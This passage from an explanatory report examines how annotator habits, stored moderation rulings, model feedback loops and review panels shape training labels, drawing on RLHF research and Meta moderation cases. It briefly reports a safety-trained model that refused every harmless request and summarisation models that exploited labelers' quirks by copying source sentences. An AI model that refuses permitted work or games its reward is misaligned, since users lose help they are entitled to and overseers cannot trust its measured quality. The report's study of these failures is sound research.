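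A more realistic experiment would use data such as MultiPref, where several people judged each pair. Researchers could train one reward model on a single randomly chosen ruling per pair and another on all the rulings, then compare both models with new annotators' opinions. The errors would fall where people actually disagree, and the comparison could measure minority capture and lost dissent separately.

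## How does one reviewer's habit become the model's habit?

A model can learn one reviewer's habit when that person supplies most of the labels for a certain kind of case and the habit depends on something visible in the case. This can happen even if the training data doesn't identify the reviewer. Experiments have shown that models learn the quirks of individual annotators, but the best-known examples from commercial AI involve habits that several reviewers shared.

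### From a habit to a rule

Suppose a moderator named Dana covers a gaming forum at night. She removes every comment that tells someone to "touch grass" (slang for spending less time online), while her colleagues would keep nine out of ten. Most of these comments appeared at night, so Dana ruled on 70 of the 100 in the training data. She removed all 70, and her colleagues removed 3 of the other 30. A classifier that learns the share of removals will score new comments of this kind at 0.73. With a single removal cutoff of 0.5, it will remove all of them, including the daytime comments that Dana would never have seen.

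If Dana labels a share *d* of these comments, the score is

$$d \times 1 + (1-d) \times 0.1$$

which passes 0.5 once she labels more than 44% of them. If she had labeled only five of the 100, the score would be about 0.15 and the comments would stay up. Her share of the whole dataset hardly matters. Seventy rulings are less than 0.01% of a million labels, but they are most of what the classifier knows about "touch grass".

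The habit also has to correlate with something in the model's input. If Dana is stricter when she is tired, but the comments she reads then look like any others, her extra removals are random noise to the model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a more harmful possibility, that changes in a rater's state during the work systematically distort the labels and that the distortion persists through the reward model.

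Training on preference pairs can also turn a mild preference into a near-constant behavior. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, added signatures to AI answers and simulated 60 annotators who favored certain first names. One attribute was whether a name was typical of Black or white Americans. On this attribute, 40 annotators favored one group of names and 20 favored the other, so the majority's preferred names won only about 67% of the comparisons in which nothing else differed. After DPO training, two language models that had used both groups of names about equally gave the majority's preferred names a probability of about 99%.

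The mathematics of DPO explains the jump. A preference of size *c*, measured in log-odds, multiplies the model's odds of choosing the favored version by

$$e^{c/\beta}$$

where β controls how far training may move the model from its starting point. A 67% preference gives a *c* of 0.7. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 1,100, and even odds become near-certainty.

Ferrara and colleagues also prove that the trained model cannot reproduce differences between annotators, because it gets no information about who voted. It can reproduce only what they have in common on average. When 60 people do equal amounts of work, one person's quirk barely moves that average, but Dana's rulings make up most of the average for "touch grass." The experiment didn't include a dominant annotator, so applying its findings to Dana rests on arithmetic.

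### Twenty people and 80% of the data

A few people can supply most of a dataset's labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic chose its regular crowdworkers. The company looked at its roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data at that point, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. The finished datasets held about 162,000 comparisons. If the same proportion applied throughout, those 20 workers supplied an average of about 6,500 comparisons each, or 4% of the total.

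The workers chose what to talk about, so someone with only a 4% share overall could still have asked most of the questions about wine and judged most of the answers. Anthropic generally discouraged repetition, which should have limited this. There is also some evidence that individual quirks partly averaged out. On about 320 test comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

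### Models that learn the annotator

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, directly tested whether models learn the habits of the people who write their data. They used the language model BERT and three datasets for which crowdworkers had written sentences or questions. Two of these, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, contain multiple-choice questions. In the third, MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

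| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Examples from the five most prolific | 53% | 70% | 22% |
| Accuracy without annotator's ID | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with annotator's ID | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |
| Change in accuracy on unseen annotators, in points | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

The researchers first added a code for the annotator to each example. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. They then trained BERT to guess which of the most prolific annotators had written an example. For the top five annotators in CommonsenseQA, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On MNLI, its scores stayed below 0.5.

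For the last row of the table, Geva and colleagues held out all the examples from five less active annotators, trained on everyone else's, and tested on the held-out examples. They compared the resulting accuracy with that from a random split of the same size, and repeated this with five different groups of annotators per dataset. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower than with the random split for all five groups.

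The score could also be lower because some annotators write harder questions. To check this, the researchers held out one prolific annotator's examples at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of them into the training data, keeping its size constant. Accuracy on that person's remaining examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Question difficulty alone would not explain this gain, so the model must have been learning how that person wrote. The change was marginal in MNLI, which had far more examples, spread more evenly among annotators.

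These annotators wrote the text as well as the answers, which gave the model many more clues than a moderator's yes or no would. Anthropic's crowdworkers fall in between, since they wrote the prompts and a model wrote the answers. BERT is also tiny by current standards.

More recent work deliberately models annotators' habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trains a separate set of add-on weights to imitate each annotator's labels and explanations. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) tests its models separately on annotators who were and weren't in the training data. In preference data, Ferrara and colleagues estimated each simulated annotator's leaning from the votes alone, and their estimates closely matched the true values (correlations of 0.95 and 0.98). These studies support the premise that labels carry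 a recognizable trace of the person who made them, though none directly repeats the 2019 experiment with current models.

### The US suicide hotline

A frequently cited example of a reviewer's habit comes from OpenAI. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) argue that annotators with vague instructions fall back on personal biases, which can lead to unintended model behavior. They say that "some annotators in one of our experiments", when ranking answers to messages about self-harm, favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number. The number would not have helped users elsewhere.

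That claim covers only what annotators preferred, not how many of them preferred it or whether a model trained on their rankings went on to give people in other countries the American number. That outcome is plausible, since a phone number is visible to a model and the user's location often isn't. Similarly, Bai and colleagues report that their crowdworkers often preferred answers containing links that didn't work. A reward model that processes only the text cannot distinguish a dead link from a working one.

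Mu and colleagues describe a case where a small amount of skewed data changed a trained model. Their first model trained with human safety data refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. Annotators had rated four answers to each prompt, but only a third of the harmless prompts included a refusal with a low rating. Highly rated refusals therefore outnumbered poorly rated ones three to one, and the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The team added refusals of harmless prompts as bad examples, and the next model no longer refused everything.

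This happened because the instructions hadn't specified how often to include a refusal, not because of any annotator's taste. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but as with Dana's 70 rulings, that was enough because the rest of the data contained little about that kind of case.

### Do labelers explain "delve"?

After ChatGPT's release, words such as "delve" and "intricate" became much more common in scientific abstracts. One popular explanation is that chatbots learned them from labelers in countries where the words are more common, such as Nigeria. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) looked for 21 overused words in collections of English from different countries and found no variety in which they were especially frequent. The collections contain only about a million words for most varieties, so they could easily miss a modest difference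 in rare words.

Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. Overall, participants had no significant preference, but they liked abstracts less when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

A larger follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), reported that people slightly preferred text with more of the words an AI assistant overuses. The researchers compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before and one from after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The assistant version used "nuanced" about 84 times as often. They then showed 400 people, mostly in Africa, pairs of abstracts that differed in how many of the assistant's overused words they contained. After the researchers excluded careless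 participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices went to the version with more of these words.

The paper reports this preference as highly significant, but its main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, even though each participant made up to 20 of them. A second analysis accounts for repeated choices by the same person, but its reported significance is for a difference from 0%, not from 50%, which would mean no preference. Recalculating from the published figures gives a range of roughly 49% to 55%, which includes 50%. When the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time, so the experiment does not support labelers' taste as the source of that word.

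A very small preference could still matter, because DPO can strongly amplify it. But the model's habit may have other causes. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) found the phrase "testament to" 222 times per million words in AI text and 7 times in comparable human text. The phrase was common in assistant models from several companies and rare or absent in models without assistant training. The paper suggests that companies train their assistants partly on text from other models, which would let a stock phrase spread without any labeler preferring it. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes chatbots' frequent self-correction for emphasis, as in "it's not a job, it's a calling", to human feedback, but calls this attribution "inferential".

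There is good evidence that assistant training changes a model's vocabulary, but only weak evidence that labelers' taste is the reason. The evidence is weaker still for any individual labeler's taste, which these studies did not examine. The habit is also not permanent, since *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer models have stopped using "delve" and "intricate".

### Testing with the same reviewers

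Companies usually test a model on labels they set aside before training. If the same people made both the training and test labels, the model scores higher by copying their rulings. In the "touch grass" example, a classifier that removes every comment matches 73% of the labels in a random test sample but would match only 10% of the labels from Dana's colleagues.

Ziegler and colleagues saw this risk in OpenAI's early experiments with summaries. They told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but said nothing about copying, and some labelers used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred these to human-written summaries. The researchers called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labelers who had trained it, because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks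 of the labeling process. They published samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

Ferrara and colleagues give a mathematical version of this problem. Suppose every annotator prefers longer answers. Either longer answers are better, or every annotator is biased toward length by the same amount. Both would produce exactly the same votes, so collecting more votes from the same annotators cannot show which is true.

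### Splits, caps and outside reviewers

Geva and colleagues recommend splitting the data by annotator, so that all of one person's examples go either into training or into the test. A company can run this alongside an ordinary random split and compare the scores. A large gap is a warning, but it doesn't show whose rulings are right. If the test contained only Dana's labels, a model trained on her colleagues' labels would fail on every "touch grass" comment. Moving a few of the held-out person's examples into training, as in the 2019 experiment, helps show whether that person's cases are unusually difficult.

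Ferrara and colleagues' method estimates each annotator's bias to keep it out of the trained model. It removed 81% to 95% of the shift toward the favored names, and about half of the extra length that a model learned from real annotators. The method works only for features specified in advance. It also requires a record of who made each label, which few public preference datasets include. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating these identifiers as personal data.

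Capping each person's share of the labels prevents one reviewer from dominating. If Dana could supply no more than 20% of the "touch grass" labels, the score would fall from 0.73 to 0.28. The cap has to apply to each kind of case, because a 5% limit on the whole dataset would still let her label all of these comments. Colleagues can rule on the remainder, or the company can give her extra labels less weight. Assigning cases at random has much the same effect if enough reviewers are qualified to judge them.

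To catch a habit that all the reviewers share, a company needs held-out reviewers, who judge the finished model but contribute nothing to its training. Neither a cap nor a split by annotator will catch it. Held-out reviewers are most useful when they differ from the original group in whatever might have caused the habit. For the hotline problem, the company would want reviewers who live outside the United States.

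## How does a stored ruling shape later rulings?

A mistaken ruling can decide many later cases even if nearly everyone who reviews those cases again disagrees with it. In the clearest example, Facebook repeatedly removed a cartoon about the Colombian police because of one wrong entry in a match bank. Stored rulings can also have slower effects by changing what the next model learns, what verdict a reviewer sees on screen, and which cases reach a reviewer at all. The evidence for these slower effects comes mostly from simulations and small experiments.

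### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during widespread protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It resembled the national police crest but showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, in January 2022, Meta's software removed the comment because the cartoon matched an image in a bank of material on criminal organizations. By then it had been viewed three times, and no user had reported it.

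The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, describes how a human reviewer mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank of images. Meta's software converts each banked image into a string of data called a hash, which it uses to recognize copies. Some banks check only new uploads, but others also scan existing posts, so a new ruling can affect a comment more than a year old.

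Meta rejected the user's appeal but switched its reason for removing the cartoon from the policy on dangerous organizations to the one on incitement. It later conceded that both decisions were wrong. Of 215 appeals against removals of the cartoon, 210 (98%) succeeded, but the image stayed in the bank, so the software could go on removing other copies. The removals and successful appeals had triggered an alert to Meta's engineers at about the time the user's comment was removed, yet the image was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta then reversed the remaining removals and the penalties that went with them.

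Success rates on appeal are usually hard to interpret because people choose which removals to contest. Here the posts all contained the same picture, so the appeals amount to about 200 new rulings on one case, although some reviewers may have handled several of them. If the bank had worked by majority, these rulings would have been more than enough to overturn the original. The total number of removals is unknown because Meta barred the Board from publishing it.

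Meta told the Oversight Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank of this kind. If that rule applied when the cartoon was added, two reviewers made the same mistake. If two reviewers each misjudge one image in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about one image in a hundred. But their mistakes may not be independent here, because a drawing of uniformed men with batons could easily mislead both reviewers in the same way.

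Mistakes in the other direction are harder to notice. A bank can also hold images that Meta has judged harmless, and the software then ignores copies of them. If a reviewer wrongly stores a harmful image as harmless, nobody receives a removal notice, so no appeals can set off an alert. Harmful copies can also stay up when an image is missing from the bank. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) describes two fake nude images, one resembling an American public figure and one an Indian public figure. Meta banked the American image because of media reports, but added the Indian one only after the Board asked.

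### Past rulings as precedents

The bank at Xiaohongshu, described earlier, matches a new post to similar cases as well as copies, and takes a vote among up to 16 of them. For a familiar kind of post, this gives some protection against a bad entry, because the other cases can outvote it. For an unusual post, only one entry may be similar enough to count, and the result then depends on that entry alone.

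Retrieval can also prevent a company from learning that a ruling was unusual. Suppose a post contains a new insult that resembles nothing in the bank. The post goes to a human reviewer, who leaves it up although most colleagues would have removed it. If the company stores that ruling, the next post with the insult matches it and stays up automatically. No second reviewer sees the insult, so the company never records the majority's view. Waiting for several independent rulings before storing a verdict would reduce this risk but require more reviews.

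### Models trained on their own decisions

A classifier's decisions can shape its later ones if they are reused as training labels, even though it has no single entry to look up. Suppose moderators review 100 nearly identical posts and remove 70 of them. A classifier trained on those labels, with a single cutoff at 0.5, removes every later post of this kind. If the company then adds 100 more such posts to the training data, 80 labeled by the classifier and 20 by people, the classifier removes all 80 and people remove 14. Removals now make up 164 of the 200 labels, or 82%, up from 70%.

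If the company does this every round, the share reaches 90% after five rounds and approaches 94% with further rounds. Nothing changes for the users, because their posts were removed from the start, but the record of disagreement fades. If the company later decides to escalate every post that scores between 0.1 and 0.9, these posts may already score too high to be sent to a human reviewer.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a limit on how far this kind of feedback can push a model. Each round adds *m* examples with human labels and *k* examples with the model's own labels. The limit depends on δ, which is the most by which one round of training exaggerates a tendency in the data:

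$$\text{total drift} \le \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The drift can never exceed 2δ if people supply half of the new labels, or 5δ if they supply a fifth. A model that reproduces the proportions of labels in its data has a δ near zero and stays stable over any number of rounds, but one that always gives the most likely answer can have a large δ. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photos of female health workers in which nothing distinguishes doctors from nurses. If two thirds of the labels are "nurse", the best single guess for every photo is "nurse".

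Their experiments showed that training on a model's own labels can leave a bias nearly unchanged or amplify it. In one experiment, half of the training images showed dogs, and the model supplied 80% of the new labels for 90 rounds. The share of images it called dogs rose by less than one percentage point, and its overall accuracy improved because it had more data. In the other, a model labeled photos of activities such as cooking, in categories where the data labeled about 70% of the people as female. After 16 rounds, the model labeled 97% of them as female.

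In this case, most of that increase came from ordinary training, before any feedback. The first model, trained only on human labels, already predicted "female" 90% of the time, so the feedback loop added only seven of the 27 points. Having people supply half of the new labels made little difference, since the model still reached 95%.

Taori and Hashimoto assume that people keep labeling to the same standard as before. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, studied what happens when the people are biased and nobody else can check them. In a closed pipeline, the same reviewers label the training data and decide the cases that the classifier passes to them. A second model, the deferrer, gives each reviewer and the classifier a weight for each case. The system then repeats three steps:

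1. It combines the verdicts, using the weights, and treats the result as the correct label.
2. It retrains the classifier on that label.
3. It raises the weight of everyone who matched the label and lowers the weight of everyone who didn't.

Suppose 75% of reviewers judge posts in dialect A perfectly but only toss a coin on dialect B, while the other 25% do the reverse. If the system picks one reviewer at random for each post, it gets 87.5% of dialect A right and 62.5% of dialect B. Keswani and colleagues show that retraining does not reduce this 25-point gap. This is easiest to see when only one person rules on each post. That person's ruling is also the label, so the two always match, and the system never learns to rely less on any reviewer.

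Second opinions would help if reviewers' mistakes were random. On dialect B, a reliable reviewer would match a colleague's label 62.5% of the time, while one labelling at random would match only 50% of the time, so the system could gradually tell them apart. But when most reviewers share a mistake, extra votes can make the result worse.

*Designing Closed-Loop Models for Task Allocation* (Keswani, Celis and colleagues, 2023) simulated such a case with 10,000 items in three subject areas and three annotators, each of whom was always right in one area and right only 20% of the time in the other two. If all three vote and err independently, the majority is wrong whenever both non-specialists are wrong, which happens 64% of the time. The specialist then matches the majority label on 36% of the items and each non-specialist matches it on 84%, so a system that rewards agreement will learn to rely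 less on the specialist than on the other two.

Three existing methods labeled between 41% and 50% of the items correctly, about the same as random assignment (47%). One method sent only 17% of the items to the right specialist, compared with 33% for random assignment, although its results varied widely between runs. To fix this, the researchers started the system with a rough guess about who knew what, giving the right specialist a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.15 each. Accuracy rose to 79% when the system used the guess only at the start, and to 90% when it kept using the guess but gradually reduced its weight. In the 2022 paper's version of this test, with two simulated experts, accuracy was 60% without a guess and 92% in one run with a weak guess.

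The improvements were much smaller on real text. In 2022, the team used 25,000 tweets in two dialects and 40 simulated reviewers, 30 of whom were worse at one dialect. Randomly chosen committees were 21 points less accurate on one dialect than on the other. A starting guess of two suitable reviewers for each dialect narrowed the gap to 16 or 18 points, depending on the algorithm.

The 2023 study also used real people's rulings on whether 25,500 news comments attacked someone's identity. The starting guess matched annotators to comments about their own demographic group. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.5, the better algorithm scored 0.62 against a separate group's majority vote, and the older methods scored 0.60. Against the majority vote of annotators from the group the comment was about, it scored 0.71, and the best older method scored 0.66. This second gain may be overstated,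 because the annotators whose votes defined the right answers could also be assigned comments to judge. The simulations show that a closed loop can suppress correct minority rulings, but they assume far larger differences in skill than the researchers found among these annotators.

### Reviewers who see the machine's verdict

A label assigned by a person can still repeat a language model's suggestion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 annotators, who marked which themes, such as vaccine hesitancy or housing, came up in quotes from community discussions in New York and Boston. Five people judged each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some annotators saw only the quote. Others also saw themes suggested by a language model, shown as a plain list, a list marked as coming from AI, or themes already highlighted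 on the form.

Annotators often adopted the suggestions, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. The suggestions did not make them faster. On the New York quotes, annotators without suggestions averaged 54 seconds per quote, while those with suggestions averaged between 66 and 91, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. Annotators with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers on these quotes. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others, so they were probably still reading.

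A model's measured performance rose significantly when researchers graded it against labels that people had made after seeing its suggestions. A company would get a similarly inflated score if it showed reviewers the model's verdict and then counted their agreement as evidence that the model is accurate.

The changed labels were not necessarily worse. More than one set of themes can fit a quote, and a suggestion may help people notice something they missed. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, a language model marked an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian. Human annotators had overlooked this clue, and the final labels agreed with the model.

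The *WhoSaidIt* team showed annotators the model's output only after they had recorded their own judgment. This preserves an independent ruling and still lets annotators use the output to catch oversights. An expert later reviewed cases chosen mainly because of disagreements. Such a review is unlikely to find mistakes that the annotator and the model both made.

Reviewers do not have to follow the machine very often for its mistakes to persist. Suppose a classifier is wrong about a certain kind of post, and 70% of reviewers would overrule it if they judged the post unaided. If reviewers accept the machine's verdict without checking in a share *f* of cases, the share of correct labels is

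$$0.7 \times (1-f)$$

which drops below one half once *f* exceeds about 29%. Most of the new labels then repeat the classifier's mistake, and a model that learns the majority view will learn it again.

Jullian Parra and colleagues got a more reassuring result from their simulation of detector checks at CERN. In the version described earlier, simulated staff got 30% of the labels wrong at random. In a second version, the staff also saw the algorithm's prediction and sometimes adopted it, with a probability that depended on the algorithm's confidence. Trained on these labels, the algorithm still became more accurate than the staff were on their own.

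When mistakes are random, copying an algorithm's verdict that is usually right improves the labels. If the algorithm is right 90% of the time and staff copy it in half of all cases, the labels go from 70% to 80% correct. But staff who always copied the algorithm would give it nothing new to learn. The simulation included no shared human bias, so it does not show what would happen if most reviewers misread the same slang word.

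People can also reject an automated decision, as reviewers did in 210 of the 215 appeals over the police cartoon. Meta's banks can give reviewers guidance on banked content, but it is unclear whether these reviewers saw any.

### Which cases reach a person

Escalation affects the training data because it determines which cases people rule on. Suppose 90% of a platform's posts are clear and 10% are borderline, and two reviewers would disagree on 2% of the clear posts and 40% of the borderline ones. In a random sample, they would disagree on 5.8% of posts. If the platform escalates only the borderline posts, the disagreement rate in its new labels is 40%, even though the reviewers are no less careful. These figures are invented, but the Bluesky study also found low agreement when two AI models disagreed about a post.

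Labels on hard cases are still useful. A classifier that already gives a post a score of 0.99 learns almost nothing from a reviewer who agrees. The more serious problem with escalation is that a mistake becomes harder to correct once the classifier is confident about it, because reviewers no longer see those posts. In the example of Dana, the moderator who removed every "touch grass" comment, the classifier gave such comments a score of 0.73. With cutoffs at 0.1 and 0.9, they would go to a reviewer, and Dana's colleagues could correct the pattern. If her rulings had pushed the score to 0.95, the software would remove the comments without human review, and no new ruling would contradict hers.

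Random checks are one way to avoid this. In another part of their simulation, Jullian Parra and colleagues trained a second program to decide when to call a person. It was rewarded for calling when the first program was likely to be wrong and penalized slightly for unnecessary calls. It learned to call mostly at the beginning and again when conditions changed halfway through. Even when it didn't call, a person had a one-in-ten chance of being assigned to label the chart.

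Those extra labels are collected regardless of the program's confidence, so they can reveal mistakes that it would never send to reviewers. If the program wrongly removed 1,000 posts of the same kind and the platform sent a random 1% of automatic removals to reviewers, they would make new rulings on about ten of those posts. The simulation did not test whether such rulings would be reliable, because every human label in this part was correct.

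### Meta's move to AI-first enforcement

Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (March 19, 2026) reported that Meta would soon rely less on outside moderation firms and use more advanced AI instead. Meta has long paid people from companies such as Accenture to review posts. According to a Meta post quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the change will take place over the next few years.

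Meta says it will switch to what it calls AI-first enforcement only when the technology consistently outperforms its existing systems in all its tests. People will still write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the most complex decisions.

The shift could strengthen the retraining loop. If the share of new labels that come from models rose from 80% to 95%, the ceiling in Taori and Hashimoto's formula would rise from 5δ to 20δ. This matters only if Meta trains its models on other models' verdicts, and Meta has not made clear publicly whether it does. If it trains only on human rulings, the loop does not arise, but more and more of those rulings will be on the cases where people are most likely to disagree.

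Better models might also remove old mistakes. Meta reports that in early tests, AI systems found more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. A model that reads context well might have recognized the police cartoon as political criticism. But like Meta's earlier error figures, the count of mistakes depends on whose rulings the company treats as correct.

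Meta's measurements of harmful content have the same weakness. The company estimates how common such content is by labeling a sample of content. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. The company attributes this apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how people labeled the sample. It now plans to use AI to help with these measurements. If the AI that labels the sample learned from the same rulings as the AI that removes posts, the estimate would not reveal a mistake they share.

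A stored ruling's influence may depend a lot on who decides appeals. In the cartoon case, the evidence against the banked image came from human reviewers who looked at it again. Meta says users will still be able to appeal and that people will make the final decision when someone contests a disabled account. It does not commit to having people make the final decision when someone contests the removal of a single post.

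According to the Oversight Board, during the Israel–Gaza conflict in 2023 Meta's systems removed a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital, then rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier's score, with no human review. If the same model had judged the appeals over the Colombian cartoon, and had learned from the mistaken ruling, most of them would probably have failed, and Meta's alert for successful appeals would have had little to detect.

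## Do adjudication panels give better training labels?

Labels from a panel of reviewers match the majority view more often than labels from one person. At OpenAI, a vote among three labelers matched the judgment of the company's researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler. Discussion can improve labels further, mainly when a case has a right answer that some reviewers missed. There is much less evidence that models trained on panel labels perform better, and the same money would buy single rulings on many more cases.

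### Three kinds of panel

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, describe three common ways to combine reviewers' rulings. In a majority vote, at least three reviewers rule independently and the most common answer becomes the label. With a tie-breaker, two or more reviewers rule independently and another, usually more senior, settles their disagreements. In a consensus panel, at least three reviewers rule independently, then discuss every disagreement until they all accept one answer. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how language researchers collect labels, also lists votes weighted by each annotator's reliability or expertise.

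### What a vote adds

Suppose each reviewer independently gives the majority view 70% of the time. In a panel of three, all three give it 34% of the time and exactly two give it 44% of the time:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 \approx 0.78$$

A panel of five reaches 84%. A panel of three needs its third ruling only when the first two reviewers disagree. They agree 58% of the time, so the company can get the same labels with an average of 2.4 rulings per case.

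A senior tie-breaker can do better than a third colleague, but only in the 42% of cases where the first two reviewers disagree. In another 9% of cases, both reviewers miss the majority view, and the tie-breaker never sees those cases. Even a perfect tie-breaker would therefore raise the share of labels that match the majority view only to 91%.

This design also gives the tie-breaker a lot of power. Suppose the tie-breaker is Dana, the moderator who removes every "touch grass" comment, while her colleagues each keep nine out of ten. Two colleagues would disagree on 18% of these comments, and Dana would remove all of those. In total, 19% would be removed, compared with about 3% if a third colleague broke the ties.

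The arithmetic is the same if the goal is the right answer under the policy and each reviewer finds it 70% of the time. But reviewers may share mistakes. Suppose that in some cases they all react to the same slang word and give the same ruling, right or wrong. A vote adds nothing in those cases:

| Cases in which all reviewers react alike | One reviewer | Panel of three | Panel of five |
|---|---|---|---|
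| None | 70% | 78% | 84% |
| A quarter | 70% | 76% | 80% |
| Half | 70% | 74% | 77% |
| All | 70% | 70% | 70% |

*Chance of the right answer*

Voting makes labels less accurate when most reviewers misunderstand a case. If only 40% of reviewers would get a case right, the majority vote of a panel of three is right about 35% of the time. *Cicero* (2019), a paper about a system in which online workers argue over their answers, warns that voting often fails on the hardest problems for this reason.

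The choice of panel members matters too. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), teams of three looked for arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. One team had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 on one batch of texts and 0.75 on another. A team that shared only one member with it scored 0.28. The paper attributes most of this variation to team membership, but another team's scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.54, so the texts probably mattered as well. High agreement may just mean that panel members think alike, which would make their votes less independent.

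AI panelists have this problem too. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports that AI annotators sharing a model agreed more than those sharing an assigned persona, so one model given several personas is a poor substitute for several reviewers. The researchers also simulated discussions of 336 utterances on which two experts had initially disagreed. The simulation had both experts' original labels but reached their eventual consensus only about half the time. If the consensus was always one of those two labels, choosing between them at random would have done about as well.

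### Three votes at OpenAI

In the part of OpenAI's summary data where Stiennon and colleagues had enough comparisons shared between labelers, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the researchers were always right and the labelers' mistakes were independent, agreement would have reached 81%. The shortfall could mean that labelers made some of the same mistakes.

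But the researchers often disagreed with each other too. If researchers and labelers were equally reliable and every comparison were equally hard, each person would pick the majority's answer 83% of the time, and a vote of three would pick it 92% of the time. That vote would match a researcher's own choice 78% of the time, very close to the actual result.

The five-point gain suggests that voting can remove a good share of the labels that go against the majority, because voting would not have raised agreement if all the disagreement had come from comparisons that split people evenly. Stiennon and colleagues give no margin of error for the gain, and the shared comparisons may not be typical of the rest.

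### Venire's selective panels

Moderators rarely have time to vote on every post, so Koshy and colleagues designed Venire to reserve panels for the cases that need them. A Reddit moderator who opens a reported comment can rule alone or send it to a panel. Panel cases stay in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, and the majority decides. Each moderator can see the other votes only after voting.

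Venire uses BERT to suggest which cases should go to a panel. The researchers trained the model on past rulings, each tagged with a code for the moderator who made it, so it learned to predict how each moderator would rule on a new comment. From these predictions, Venire estimates what share of the team would remove the comment and how likely two moderators are to disagree.

Venire recommends a panel when it predicts that less than 70% of the team will agree. It also warns a moderator when it predicts that at least 80% of the team would reject their ruling. This warning could have caught Dana's removals, because the model attributes her habit to her rather than to the team. The model would first need enough of her colleagues' rulings on similar comments to learn that they disagree with her.

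Koshy and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. The first used social media comments that five people had rated for toxicity. In the second, 34 online workers applied r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness and hostility. Each simulation started with one person's ruling and sent some cases for a second opinion, adding a third vote if the first two differed. The researchers then checked how often the outcome matched the majority vote of everyone who had rated the comment.

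| | Toxicity data | Reddit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 107,620 | 3,480 |
| Rulings per training comment | 5 | 1 |
| Accuracy in predicting the majority | 87% | 77% |
| Cases sent to panels to approach the consistency of universal review | Just over 30% | About 60% |
| Implied rulings per case | 1.3 to 1.6 | 1.6 to 2.2 |

Sending every case to a panel would take between two and three rulings per case, so the savings are real in both simulations. The Reddit test is closer to a real moderation log, where most cases have only one ruling.

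These results depended on how the researchers chose the cases. The best method picked cases where the first ruling differed most from the predicted majority. Picking the cases where reviewers were predicted to disagree most did not seem to improve consistency, because when opinion is evenly split, a panel is almost as likely to side with the minority as with the majority. A company that sends its most controversial posts to three reviewers may therefore learn where its rules are unclear without getting much more consistent labels.

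The toxicity simulation probably overstates the benefit of panels because the panel members came from the same five people whose majority counted as the right answer. If four of the five agree, any panel of three drawn from the five will reach the same majority. Three new reviewers from a population that splits 80–20 would reach it only about 90% of the time.

Both simulations also measured agreement with the majority, not correctness. A moderator and a model can make the same mistake, and Venire would then not recommend a panel. In a trial with six moderators, four said they would not start a panel when the model agreed with them.

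The trial also revealed a weakness in how Venire hides votes. It hides colleagues' votes but shows its predictions of them, so a moderator can still learn how the others will probably vote. Three of the six moderators said the predictions did not sway their rulings, but Koshy and colleagues acknowledge that people can be biased without realizing it.

### Retina photographs

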